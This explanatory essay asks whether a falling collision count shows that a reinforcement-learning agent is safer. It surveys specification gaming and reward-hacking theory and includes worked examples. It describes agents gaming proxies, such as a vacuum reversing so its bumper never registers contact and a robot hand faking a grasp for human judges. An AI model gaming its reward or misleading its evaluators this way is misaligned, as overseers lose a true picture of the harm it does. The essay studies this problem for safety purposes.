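# Do fewer collisions mean that a reinforcement-learning agent is safer?

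## What a collision count records and what safe action means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Engineers use it for robots, simulated cars and game-playing programs. When the agent moves among walls, furniture or traffic, developers often report its collision rate. That rate can fall without the agent becoming safer, though readers often assume that a lower rate means a safer agent. A simple household example shows how this can happen.

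A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, a household robot vacuum, and wanted it to move around without bumping into things. The reward scheme encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on its back to register collisions. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which a learning system satisfied its stated objective without doing what was intended, includes the story. The list cites a tweet as the original source and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on.

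The entry is thin evidence for most purposes, because it has no training time, no log of bumper presses, no count of what the robot hit while reversing and no second trial. It supports the possibility that a robot penalized for bumper presses may learn to move in ways the penalty doesn't cover. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how much the furniture was damaged. The mechanism is at least easy to believe, because the same list includes a similar published case, a Lego robot that Vamplew described in 2004. That robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to back up along a straight stretch, by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round a bend.

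Some collections are better checked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathered first-hand, fact-checked accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for machine learning in general, with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved. Checking makes each story more credible, but the collections still aren't representative samples, because people don't submit cases where a robot learned to avoid obstacles as intended.

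### How a collision penalty enters training

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps. At each step the agent finds itself in some state (for the vacuum, its position and surroundings, of which its sensors give a partial reading). It takes an action, such as driving forward or turning, and receives a reward, which is a single number. A run of steps from a start to an end is an episode: one cleaning round, say, or one trip to a goal. The rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy over many episodes towards a higher expected total,

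J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t and T the last step. Many versions give later rewards a smaller weight. Dharna and colleagues offer the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

A collision penalty is one more term in the reward. Smingleigh's tweet gives no formula, but the simplest that fits is r_t = v_t − λb_t, where v_t is speed, b_t is 1 when the bumper closes and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for one bump, in units of speed. Suppose the robot would run into something in a fraction p of its steps whether it drove forwards or backwards. It earns an average of v − λp per step driving forwards, and v driving backwards, because those collisions don't close the bumper. Reversing therefore earns more for any positive λ, and a harsher penalty widens the gap.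 A robot jammed against a wall loses speed, so the speed term may still lower its reward for a dead stop in reverse, provided the robot measures speed by ground covered and not by wheel turns. Glancing blows would lower its reward little either way.

Published driving work uses rewards with the same structure but more terms. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a testbed of miniature cars. Their reward combines terms for speed and for keeping to the reference path with penalties for hitting other vehicles, hitting road boundaries and coming too close to either. The closeness penalty matters because an agent that learns only from contact gets no signal from a near miss. Other designs take collisions out of the reward, measure them separately and train the agent to keep them below a limit.

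### From a contact to a statistic

Several stages lie between a wheel touching a table leg and a figure in a results table, and information can drop out at each.

On the vacuum, the sensor is a switch behind a front panel. In a simulator it is a line of code, and the code may define contact in a way few readers would guess. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, studied agents that follow written directions ("turn left by the kitchen table") through scanned buildings in a simulator named Habitat. Habitat does not compute bodies striking one another. It keeps the agent, which it treats as a cylinder, on a map of walkable floor, and it raises a collision flag when that map cuts a commanded movement short:

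‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖²,

where p is the starting position, p* the commanded end point and p′ the end point that the map allows. The flag carries no force, speed or damage, and no information about what stood in the way. Only forward steps can raise it, and an object missing from the map cannot raise it at all. The error runs in the other direction too: the map has edges where the robot's depth camera finds no surface, and a step across such an edge counts as a collision with nothing visible.

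Some programs for the same task infer a collision from the robot's failure to move instead of reading the simulator's collision flag. Pham and colleagues reproduced that rule, counting a contact when a forward command moves the robot less than a tenth of a millimetre. But in the usual simulator setting, a robot that hits a wall slides along it and so keeps moving. The rule therefore detected no contact in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which the flag had recorded one. For one agent, ETP-R1, 6.4% of successful episodes included a contact according to the movement rule, compared with 41.7% according to the flag.

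A "collision rate" may involve no contact. In *MUSON* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians, human evaluators look at a scene and a model's proposed action, then judge whether the action would end in a collision. The rate is the share of proposed actions that they judge would end in one.

An event rule then determines when raw readings count as one collision. Beerwerth and colleagues track their model cars with a ceiling camera. Its position estimates are noisy, so an overlap between two cars counts as a collision only if it lasts three consecutive steps of 0.1 seconds, and the collision ends only after five steps without overlap. This sensibly guards against false collisions, but it also misses real contact that appears in only one or two steps and counts two collisions in quick succession as one.

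The rule for counting collisions can reverse a result. Pham and colleagues fitted several agents with a guard, a program that blocks forward moves likely to hit something, and ran them with sliding switched off. For one agent, CMA, steps with contact fell from 299.8 to 6.3 per episode, while separate contact events rose from 3.63 to 5.78. An unguarded robot can press against one wall for hundreds of steps, which counts as one event, while a guarded robot touches, turns away and touches again, which counts as two. When the researchers merged contacts within twelve movements of each other, the guarded agent also had fewer events than the unguarded one. The rise was therefore largely due to how events were counted, but someone who saw only the original event count would have concluded that the guard made things worse.

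Some counting rules also consider who was at fault. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a study of simulated drivers, reports both the share of episodes with any collision between vehicles and an at-fault rate, which includes only the collisions that a scoring rule attributes to the agent. A crash attributed to the other driver still counts in the first rate but not in the second.

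To compare collision counts, researchers divide them by a measure of exposure, meaning the distance, time or number of encounters in which a collision could have happened. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), also on simulated driving, reports the percentage of episodes with a collision, the number of collisions per 1,000 time steps and the number per kilometre. These rates can change in opposite directions. In an invented example, an agent drives 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, covers 100 kilometres and crashes once in each of 20 episodes. After further training, it drives at half the speed, covers 50 kilometres in the same number of episodes and steps, and crashes once in each of 12 episodes. Collisions fall from 20% to 12% of episodes and from 0.2 to 0.12 per 1,000 steps, but rise from 0.2 to 0.24 per kilometre.

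| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 20% | 12% |
| Collisions per 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Two of the figures fall by 40% and the third rises by 20%. Both results are correct. Time may be the right measure of exposure for a robot on a timed patrol, but for a delivery robot that must cover the distance anyway, the per-kilometre figure better reflects what its owner will experience. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on vision and language models, defines the collision rate as an episode's collisions divided by its number of time steps, averaged over episodes, so every step an agent spends waiting lowers the rate.

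Li and colleagues object that the collision rate counts all collisions equally, regardless of severity. The rate also combines successful and failed episodes. Across six agents, Pham and colleagues found that successful episodes accounted for between 1.2% and 42.1% of all contact steps, and failed episodes for the rest. The overall figure can therefore change substantially even if the robot's contact in successful episodes stays the same.

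Each loss described so far only makes the figure less accurate. The losses matter more when the figure becomes a training objective, because training searches for whatever behaviour raises the total, and the agent can gain reward easily by exploiting gaps in the measurement. A missing rear bumper matters little on a robot programmed to drive forwards, but it mattered a great deal once a learning agent could choose its direction of travel.

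### What people mean by safe action

Most people who are nervous about a robot in the kitchen worry less about contact itself than about things like how hard it hits. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measures severity as the change in the agent's vehicle's velocity on impact, which separates a tap in a car park from a high-energy crash even when the collision rates are identical. *DriveVLM-RL* records speed at the moment of impact for the same purpose.

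What a robot hits, or nearly hits, also matters. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) built 625 simulated kitchen scenarios. These come in matched sets that keep the route and the obstacle's position fixed and change only the obstacle, for example from a baby to a vase or a trash bin. The 18 obstacles are classed as living, fragile or robust, in descending order of the caution they call for. The researchers checked whether a robot kept more distance from the higher-caution obstacles and moved past them more slowly and smoothly. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and a policy that ignores what the obstacle is should score near 0. The policies they tested did not consistently adapt to the obstacle, even with explicit safety instructions, although further analysis showed that the policies could distinguish obstacles by how much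 caution each called for.

The main comparison used only runs that reached the goal without a collision, so every run would have had a perfect score on a collision count. Parts of the ranking are debatable, such as placing a hot chocolate in the same tier as a floor pot, but the relative ranking of the baby and the bin is hard to dispute. Because the point is about the measure, it would hold however the policies had learned.

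Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* that some collision-free drives keep ample margins throughout, while others avoid contact only because the surrounding drivers respond favourably. Both kinds of drive get the same yes-or-no collision label.

A collision count also misses damage that involves no collision. Li and colleagues describe CostNav, a benchmark that puts a price on robot navigation and accounts for turns sharp enough to spill the cargo. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had already treated such side effects as a distinct safety problem, alongside safe exploration (doing no harm while still learning) and distributional shift, where the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it trained on. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates unfamiliar conditions with a robot whose reward is built on terrain predictors.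 The predictors give arbitrary values for lava, so the robot may drive straight into it, even if it has had no collisions before.

Last, the agent should still complete its task. Luo and colleagues cite a driving-simulation contest in which a policy that never moves brings the collision rate to zero. A robot vacuum that stays parked in an empty room does seem safe, though useless, but a car that stops in a live traffic lane is much harder to call safe. Li and colleagues argue that a system that achieves safety by refusing every task is useless, so the success rate should be reported with any safety figure. On this view, the designers' true objective is a completed task with little harm.

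### Proxies, gaming and a lower count

Developers cannot directly measure whether an agent completed its task with little harm, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that designers must often build rewards from partial or imperfect measures of performance because they have no perfect one. A collision count is a reasonable proxy because it is easy to record, it is available at every step, and contact has some connection to harm.

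In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the stated objective is a reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not to the learning algorithm, which did what its designers asked. They count the training environment as part of the specification. This fits the Roomba, whose owner could have added a rear bumper, disabled reverse, or rewarded only forward motion, though each change would close only one gap in the specification.

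A better-documented case has almost the same structure. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. They saw only one camera view, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The experimenters solved that particular problem by adding visual depth cues.

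The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". But some measures remain fairly good after they become targets, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) works out conditions under which a proxy can and cannot mislead.

A count that has fallen after training therefore has three possible readings. Suppose the vacuum's bumper now closes half as often as before:

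- **Real improvement.** The robot has learned to slow down and steer round the chairs, and the floor is still clean.
- **Improvement on one dimension only.** The robot touches chairs half as often but strikes them as hard as ever, and it passes the sleeping dog at full speed. The count is correct, and the rest of what people mean by safety has stayed put or become worse.
- **Gaming.** The robot has turned round. The number fell and the thing its owner wanted did not happen.

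The boundary between the last two is not sharp. A robot that hardly leaves its dock really does have fewer collisions, and whether that counts as gaming depends on what its owner wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum and that there is no objective way to sort them.

Still, a measure can be narrow without having been gamed. Gaming requires that training find what the measure misses and change the policy to exploit it. The movement rule that Pham and colleagues tested missed most episodes with contact because the simulator let robots slide. They ran finished agents with frozen weights, so no agent was learning to beat the rule. Showing that a measure was gamed requires a second measure that played no part in training, and evidence that the two diverged. For the Roomba, the second measure could come from a strip of contact switches along the back,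 connected to a logger but not to the reward.

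## When theory says a lower count implies less harm

A second set of contact switches would expose the reversing vacuum after the fact. A developer can do some of the same work in advance, by writing out what harm consists of and checking which parts of it a collision penalty acts on. Over one episode, expected harm is

H = X · c · s + U,

where X is exposure (here, metres driven), c is the number of sensed contacts per metre, s is the average severity of a sensed contact, and U is all the harm that the sensor doesn't record, such as contacts on a side without a bumper. The collision count is N = X · c. A penalty on N puts pressure on that product and none on s or U. It also leaves open which factor falls, since a robot can touch things less often per metre or simply drive fewer metres.

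In an invented example, four policies for the vacuum each drive 100 metres per episode and clean the floor equally well, so their ranking under the true objective depends only on harm. A contact at the baseline speed does one unit of harm. The fast policy drives at twice that speed, and severity grows with the square of speed, so each of its contacts does four units.

| Policy | Sensed contacts | Severity of each | Unrecorded harm | Total harm |
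|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversing | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Fast | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |

The careful policy lowers both the count and the harm by 75% from the baseline, so comparing the counts of these two policies gives the correct ranking and the correct size of the improvement. When either of the other policies is added to the comparison, the policy with the lowest count is no longer the one that does the least harm. Reversing does twice as much harm as the baseline. The fast policy lowers the count by 80% but harm by only 20%. Its count is therefore lower than that of the careful policy, which does less than a third as much harm.

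The formula also gives break-even points. When the count falls from 2 to 0.4, severity can rise fivefold, which corresponds to a speed about 2.24 times the baseline, before the gain is lost. When the count falls from 2 to 0.1, recorded harm falls by 1.9 units, so unrecorded harm has to rise by more than 1.9 units to outweigh the fall. A developer who can put even loose limits on s and U can therefore trust that a large enough fall in the count means less harm.

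### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues turned this kind of disagreement into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the true return of a policy π (here, minus its expected harm) and J₂(π) for its proxy return (minus its expected sensed contacts). The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

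J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The reversing and careful policies are such a pair, because −4.1 is less than −0.5 while −0.1 is more than −0.5. The fast and careful policies are another. If the set contains only the baseline and careful policies, no such pair exists and the count is unhackable. Whether the count is hackable therefore depends partly on the set of policies. Disabling reverse gear and capping the motor speed would remove the reversing and fast policies from the set without any change to the bumper.

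The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same score.

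This condition is hard to satisfy because mixing policies can create a reversal even when the count ranks the original policies correctly. Suppose we add a very careful policy, with 0.2 sensed contacts and 0.2 units of harm, to the baseline and the fast policy. Count and harm rank these three in the same order. But if the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the baseline and the very careful policy, it averages 1.1 contacts and 1.1 units of harm. The fast policy has fewer contacts than this mixture (0.4) but does more harm (1.6).

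A robot that tosses a coin once per episode has to remember the result, but the theorem also covers policies without memory. For these, the proof uses visit counts. F_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits weighted less. Each return is a sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a), and the visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a solid region. Unless the two sets of rewards point the same way within that region, a small step from a point inside it can raise one return and lower the other without leaving the region. The same argument works for any set of policies whose visit counts fill a solid region. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the policies within a small margin of the best score and the policies that are nearly deterministic, so looking only at well-trained agents doesn't avoid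 the result.

The theory is less restrictive for finite sets of policies, and the set of all deterministic policies is finite here. By an earlier theorem, any true objective on a finite set has some proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of any two policies always lie on one line, so the theorem doesn't cover the baseline and careful pair. The collision count is still safe for that pair because it ranks the two policies in the same order as harm does.

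A cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, because cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher than cleaning more. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing included. The reversing policy fails that test badly, since it has 0.4 fewer sensed contacts than careful driving but four more uncounted ones.

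None of this shows that training will find the bad policy. The definition requires only that a misranked pair exist, and the theorem doesn't describe a training algorithm or its starting point. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a policy with many collisions and very little harm is enough to make the count hackable, although an agent trained to lower the count is unlikely to end up there. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly says that hackability does not settle whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. For example, a vacuum that starts out driving forwards may learn to steer round chairs and keep doing so.

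The size of a reversal matters as well, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes it into account when extending the theory to simulators. Suppose the reward is right but the simulator predicts the next state slightly wrongly. On any set of policies with volume, some pair then changes order between simulation and reality, unless the two worlds rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Reversals larger than a tolerance ε are impossible, however, if the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) with γ the discount on later rewards, is at most

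½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Here δ is the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities, measured in total variation distance, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula gives 11 steps. At a horizon of 100 steps, where the highest possible return is 100, it rules out only reversals larger than about 50, so a simulator with an error of at most 1% at each step can still give little assurance about long drives.

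### What happens to the harms left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things a proxy omits when an agent keeps optimising that proxy. In the paper's model, the state of the world has L attributes that people value, and the proxy covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a shared budget. For the vacuum, the attributes might be protection of the furniture in front of it, protection of the furniture behind it, gentle contact and a clean floor, and the budget might be time and battery charge.

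The first result is that if optimisation settles at a fixed state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some of the budget for an attribute in the proxy. The proxy score would then rise, so the original state could not have been the optimum. The reversing vacuum fits this pattern, since it gives up protection behind for a better record in front.

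That alone is not necessarily disastrous. In the paper's example, a content-recommendation system's true utility is the sum of four attributes, and its budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises only two of them raises each to about 7.07 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

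The stronger theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any chosen level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Given some technical conditions, this holds if each attribute has diminishing value and rising cost.

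The possible loss depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall, which varies greatly between machines. A small vacuum can knock a chair leg only so often and so hard, which limits the loss. A car that lowers its collision count by sacrificing something its designers forgot can lose much more. The model also assumes that attributes compete for a shared budget, which may not hold early in training. A robot that slows down may hit fewer things both in front and behind, so an uncounted harm can fall along with the counted one. The model applies once one attribute can improve only at the expense of another.

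Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove some reassuring results. If the agent must hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitably built proxy changes exactly as true utility does. For the vacuum, this means lowering the front count while holding speed and rear contacts constant, which is how the careful policy differs from the baseline. Alternatively, the designer can revise the proxy at short intervals so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. Over a short enough interval, gains in the proxy are gains in utility, provided that the agent doesn't destroy anything needlessly. Without that assumption, switching the robot off at once has the best worst-case outcome.

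A proxy can fail even if it includes every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) with pointing out that such a proxy can still be simpler than what people value, and shows that the proxy's weights alone can make it fail. If people give a very low rating to a state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some proxy that includes every attribute will drive a strong enough optimiser to that state.

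Suppose the developer notices the fast policy and adds speed to the penalty, making it n + wv, where n is the number of sensed contacts, v is speed as a multiple of the baseline and w is a weight. The careful policy's penalty is 0.5 + w and the fast policy's is 0.4 + 2w, so the fast policy still has the lower penalty for any w below 0.1. The penalty then ranks the two policies in the wrong order even though it includes everything that differs between them.

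Cross and colleagues also give a railway example. An agent controls two switches at a junction, and one of the four settings sends two trains into each other. The agent's values match human values for the three harmless settings, but it gives the crash the top score, so it is wrong about a quarter of the settings. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and one wrong value would affect under 0.1% of them, which few tests would catch. The more outcomes people regard as perfect, the more error a proxy can contain before this worst case becomes possible. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when training imposes a strict enough test.

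### Why harm can fall and then rise

Training moves toward the policy with the lowest count through a sequence of other policies, and how harm changes along the way is what matters in practice. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true objective may improve at first and then get worse.

We can again represent each policy by its visit counts. The available policies then form a many-sided solid, with deterministic policies at its corners, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. While the policy is in the interior, this also raises the true objective if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face. The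 new direction may point away from the true objective, in which case further gains in the proxy reduce the true reward.

Training might take the vacuum from baseline to careful and then, once forward driving can barely be improved, to reversing. The count falls from 2 to 0.5 to 0.1, which looks like steady progress to a developer watching it. Harm falls from 2 to 0.5 and then rises to 4.1.

To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small artificial worlds: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff along one edge, random worlds with up to 512 states, and branching trees. They blended pairs of random rewards to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, and this drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. The percentage is weak evidence of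 how often real collision penalties fail, because a random blend of rewards doesn't particularly resemble a penalty based on a bumper that covers one side of a robot. But the experiments do show that the true reward can rise and then fall even in simple environments.

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between proxy and true objective. Training should stop at the first step where

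[J₂(π_{i+1}) − J₂(π_i)] / ‖F_{i+1} − F_i‖ < sin θ · ‖R₂‖,

where F_i holds the visit counts of the i-th policy and ‖R₂‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only the parts that a policy can affect. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour. When it becomes small, the agent is changing a lot to gain a little, and some true objective within the angle θ may already be losing. If the gains per unit of change shrink steadily, no other point on the training path has a better worst case.

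In the test worlds this rule prevented every drop, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The vacuum's owner would also have trouble choosing θ. With no rear bumper, the collision count differs greatly from the harm done, so θ would have to be large, and a large θ might end training before the robot has learned to steer round chairs. An owner who didn't know about this difference would probably choose θ too small and lose the guarantee.

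Some later theorems further constrain the shape of the curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers families of output distributions controlled by one setting, the strength of the proxy. As this setting rises, a bounded true reward either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. Where that holds, a developer who measures harm at several strengths and sees it fall and then rise can expect it not to fall again at higher strengths. A robot's training path need not belong to such a family, and in Karwowski and colleagues' account it can change direction at every new face.

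How badly optimising a measure can go wrong also depends on how extreme the gap between the measure and the goal can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares gaps whose extreme values are very rare with heavy-tailed gaps, whose extreme values are less rare. It constructs a heavy-tailed case in which over-optimisation occurs at a rate that depends on how heavy the tail is. With collisions, much of the gap comes from severity, so it matters a great deal whether the worst collision does four times the usual harm or four thousand times.

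Harm can also depend on how strong the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment very well and maximises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. It gives conditions under which this agent does worse than a policy chosen with no information, unless the designer specifies what is wanted in impractical detail. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and an agent of suitably limited ability produces good results. The paper is about far more capable systems than a vacuum, and it notes that most recorded cases of reward hacking are benign, but the point about ability applies to a vacuum too. A learner too weak to discover reversing may keep driving carefully, while a better algorithm with the same penalty may learn to reverse.

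### Staying close to a reference policy

Most designers choose a proxy that works for some ordinary way of acting they have in mind, rather than for all possible policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this habit. A proxy is acceptable to begin with if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

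With the baseline as reference, the reversing policy counts as hacking because it raises harm from 2 to 4.1. The fast policy doesn't, because its harm of 1.6 is still below 2, even though including it makes the count hackable in the stricter sense of Skalse and colleagues. The looser definition, which compares harm with the baseline, seems closer to what an owner would want to know about a robot already in use. But the fast policy is still a disappointing result, since the careful policy was also available, and the looser definition doesn't count it as hacking.

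The definition leads to a guarantee. Let μ_π be the occupancy of policy π, the share of its time that it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps weighted less. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. Then the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)], with χ² = Σ μ_π²/μ_ref − 1.

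The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the reference policy's. The theorem requires that the new policy never do anything the reference policy never did. If the reference policy never reverses, the guarantee does not cover the reversing policy.

The bound gives little credit for eliminating rare events such as collisions. Suppose, using looser numbers, that the baseline reverses in 1% of its steps, senses a contact in 0.2%, and has a correlation of 0.9 between count and harm. Eliminating every sensed contact then gives a gain g of only 0.045. If the robot does this and otherwise divides its time as before, the bound is positive, at about 0.028 standard deviations. If it also reverses in 2% of steps instead of 1%, the penalty term grows to 0.048 and the bound becomes negative. A policy that reverses in 99% of steps has a penalty term of about 4.3, nearly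 a hundred times the largest possible gain. When the bound is negative, the lower count doesn't prove that harm has fallen, but harm hasn't necessarily risen either.

In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. They tested this in several settings, including a traffic simulator, a pandemic model in which the agent sets lockdown rules, an insulin-dosing simulator and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better.

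| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and agents trained with the penalty did better than it. The penalised agents closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in traffic, but only 11% in the pandemic model. The table uses the best penalty weight for each method, and a developer who can't measure true reward couldn't choose the weight this way.

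Applying the penalty to occupancy matters because a common alternative, penalising differences in the probabilities of single actions, can give a small penalty to differences that add up to a large effect. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a vacuum that is slightly more likely to turn left at each step may spend its day in a different room.

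Several papers have since tightened or tested this approach. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation, and obtain the bound

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For the vacuum that only eliminates its sensed contacts, this guarantees 0.040 standard deviations instead of 0.028. This guarantee also turns negative when the share of reversing doubles to 2%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the proxy instead of restricting the policy, and proves that optimising the repaired proxy produces a policy that does at least as well as the reference policy.

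*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests, in several small grid worlds, whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that hacks the reward. In many cases no weight did, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the good policy. The same problem would arise for the vacuum if careful driving took it as far from its old routes as reversing did.

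## Experiments on how simulators treat wall contact

What a robot learns about walls depends partly on what happens just after it touches one. Physics determines this in a real room, but a programmer has to choose it in a simulator, and the choice can greatly affect an agent's score.

### What can happen after a contact

One option is sliding, in which a step into the wall becomes a step along it. If a robot moves 0.25 metres per step and meets a wall at an angle of 20°, sliding carries it about 0.235 metres along the wall. The robot loses about 6% of a step, so a learner rewarded for progress has little reason to steer away.

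If the simulator stops the robot instead, the robot loses the whole step after the same contact, and the next step too unless it turns. This gives the agent a reason to avoid walls, but it also has to learn how to get unstuck. A third option is to end the episode, so the agent loses any remaining reward and gets no practice at recovering. The simulator can also let the agent pass through the obstacle and record the overlap. The only penalty for a collision is then the one set in the reward, and if that penalty is small, the highest-reward route may go through obstacles.

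Sliding is common in video games because it makes movement smooth for human players. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan et al., 2020) lists four research simulators that switched it on by default. Sliding was also the default in Habitat.

Agents in racing games readily use wall contact when it carries little or no penalty. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), policies trained without a wall-contact penalty did not brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls. A small fixed penalty changed nothing, and a larger one led the car to stand still. The researchers settled on a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so a fast scrape is penalized more than a slow one. Later agents kept this kind of penalty, including the one in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*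 (2024), where it is meant to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly.

### A real room and its scanned copy

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents that do well in Habitat also do well on a robot. They trained nine agents by reinforcement learning to drive to a point given by its distance and direction. The agents differed in what their cameras supplied, in how much random error the simulator added to their movements, and in whether they could slide during training.

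The researchers then arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a real room of 6.5 by 10 metres and made a 3D scan of each layout. Every agent attempted the same five trips in each layout, three times on the robot and three times in the scanned copy, for a total of 810 runs. A run succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

When the simulator used the settings from a 2019 navigation contest, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line. The correlation was low partly because the simulated scores barely varied, but that lack of variation is a serious fault in a contest, which is meant to tell agents apart.

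A second score also takes the length of the route into account. For one episode it is

S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route and p is the length of the route the agent took. Researchers call its average over episodes SPL, for success weighted by path length. Its correlation between copy and room was better, at 0.603, but 9 of the 36 possible pairs of agents still changed order between the two.

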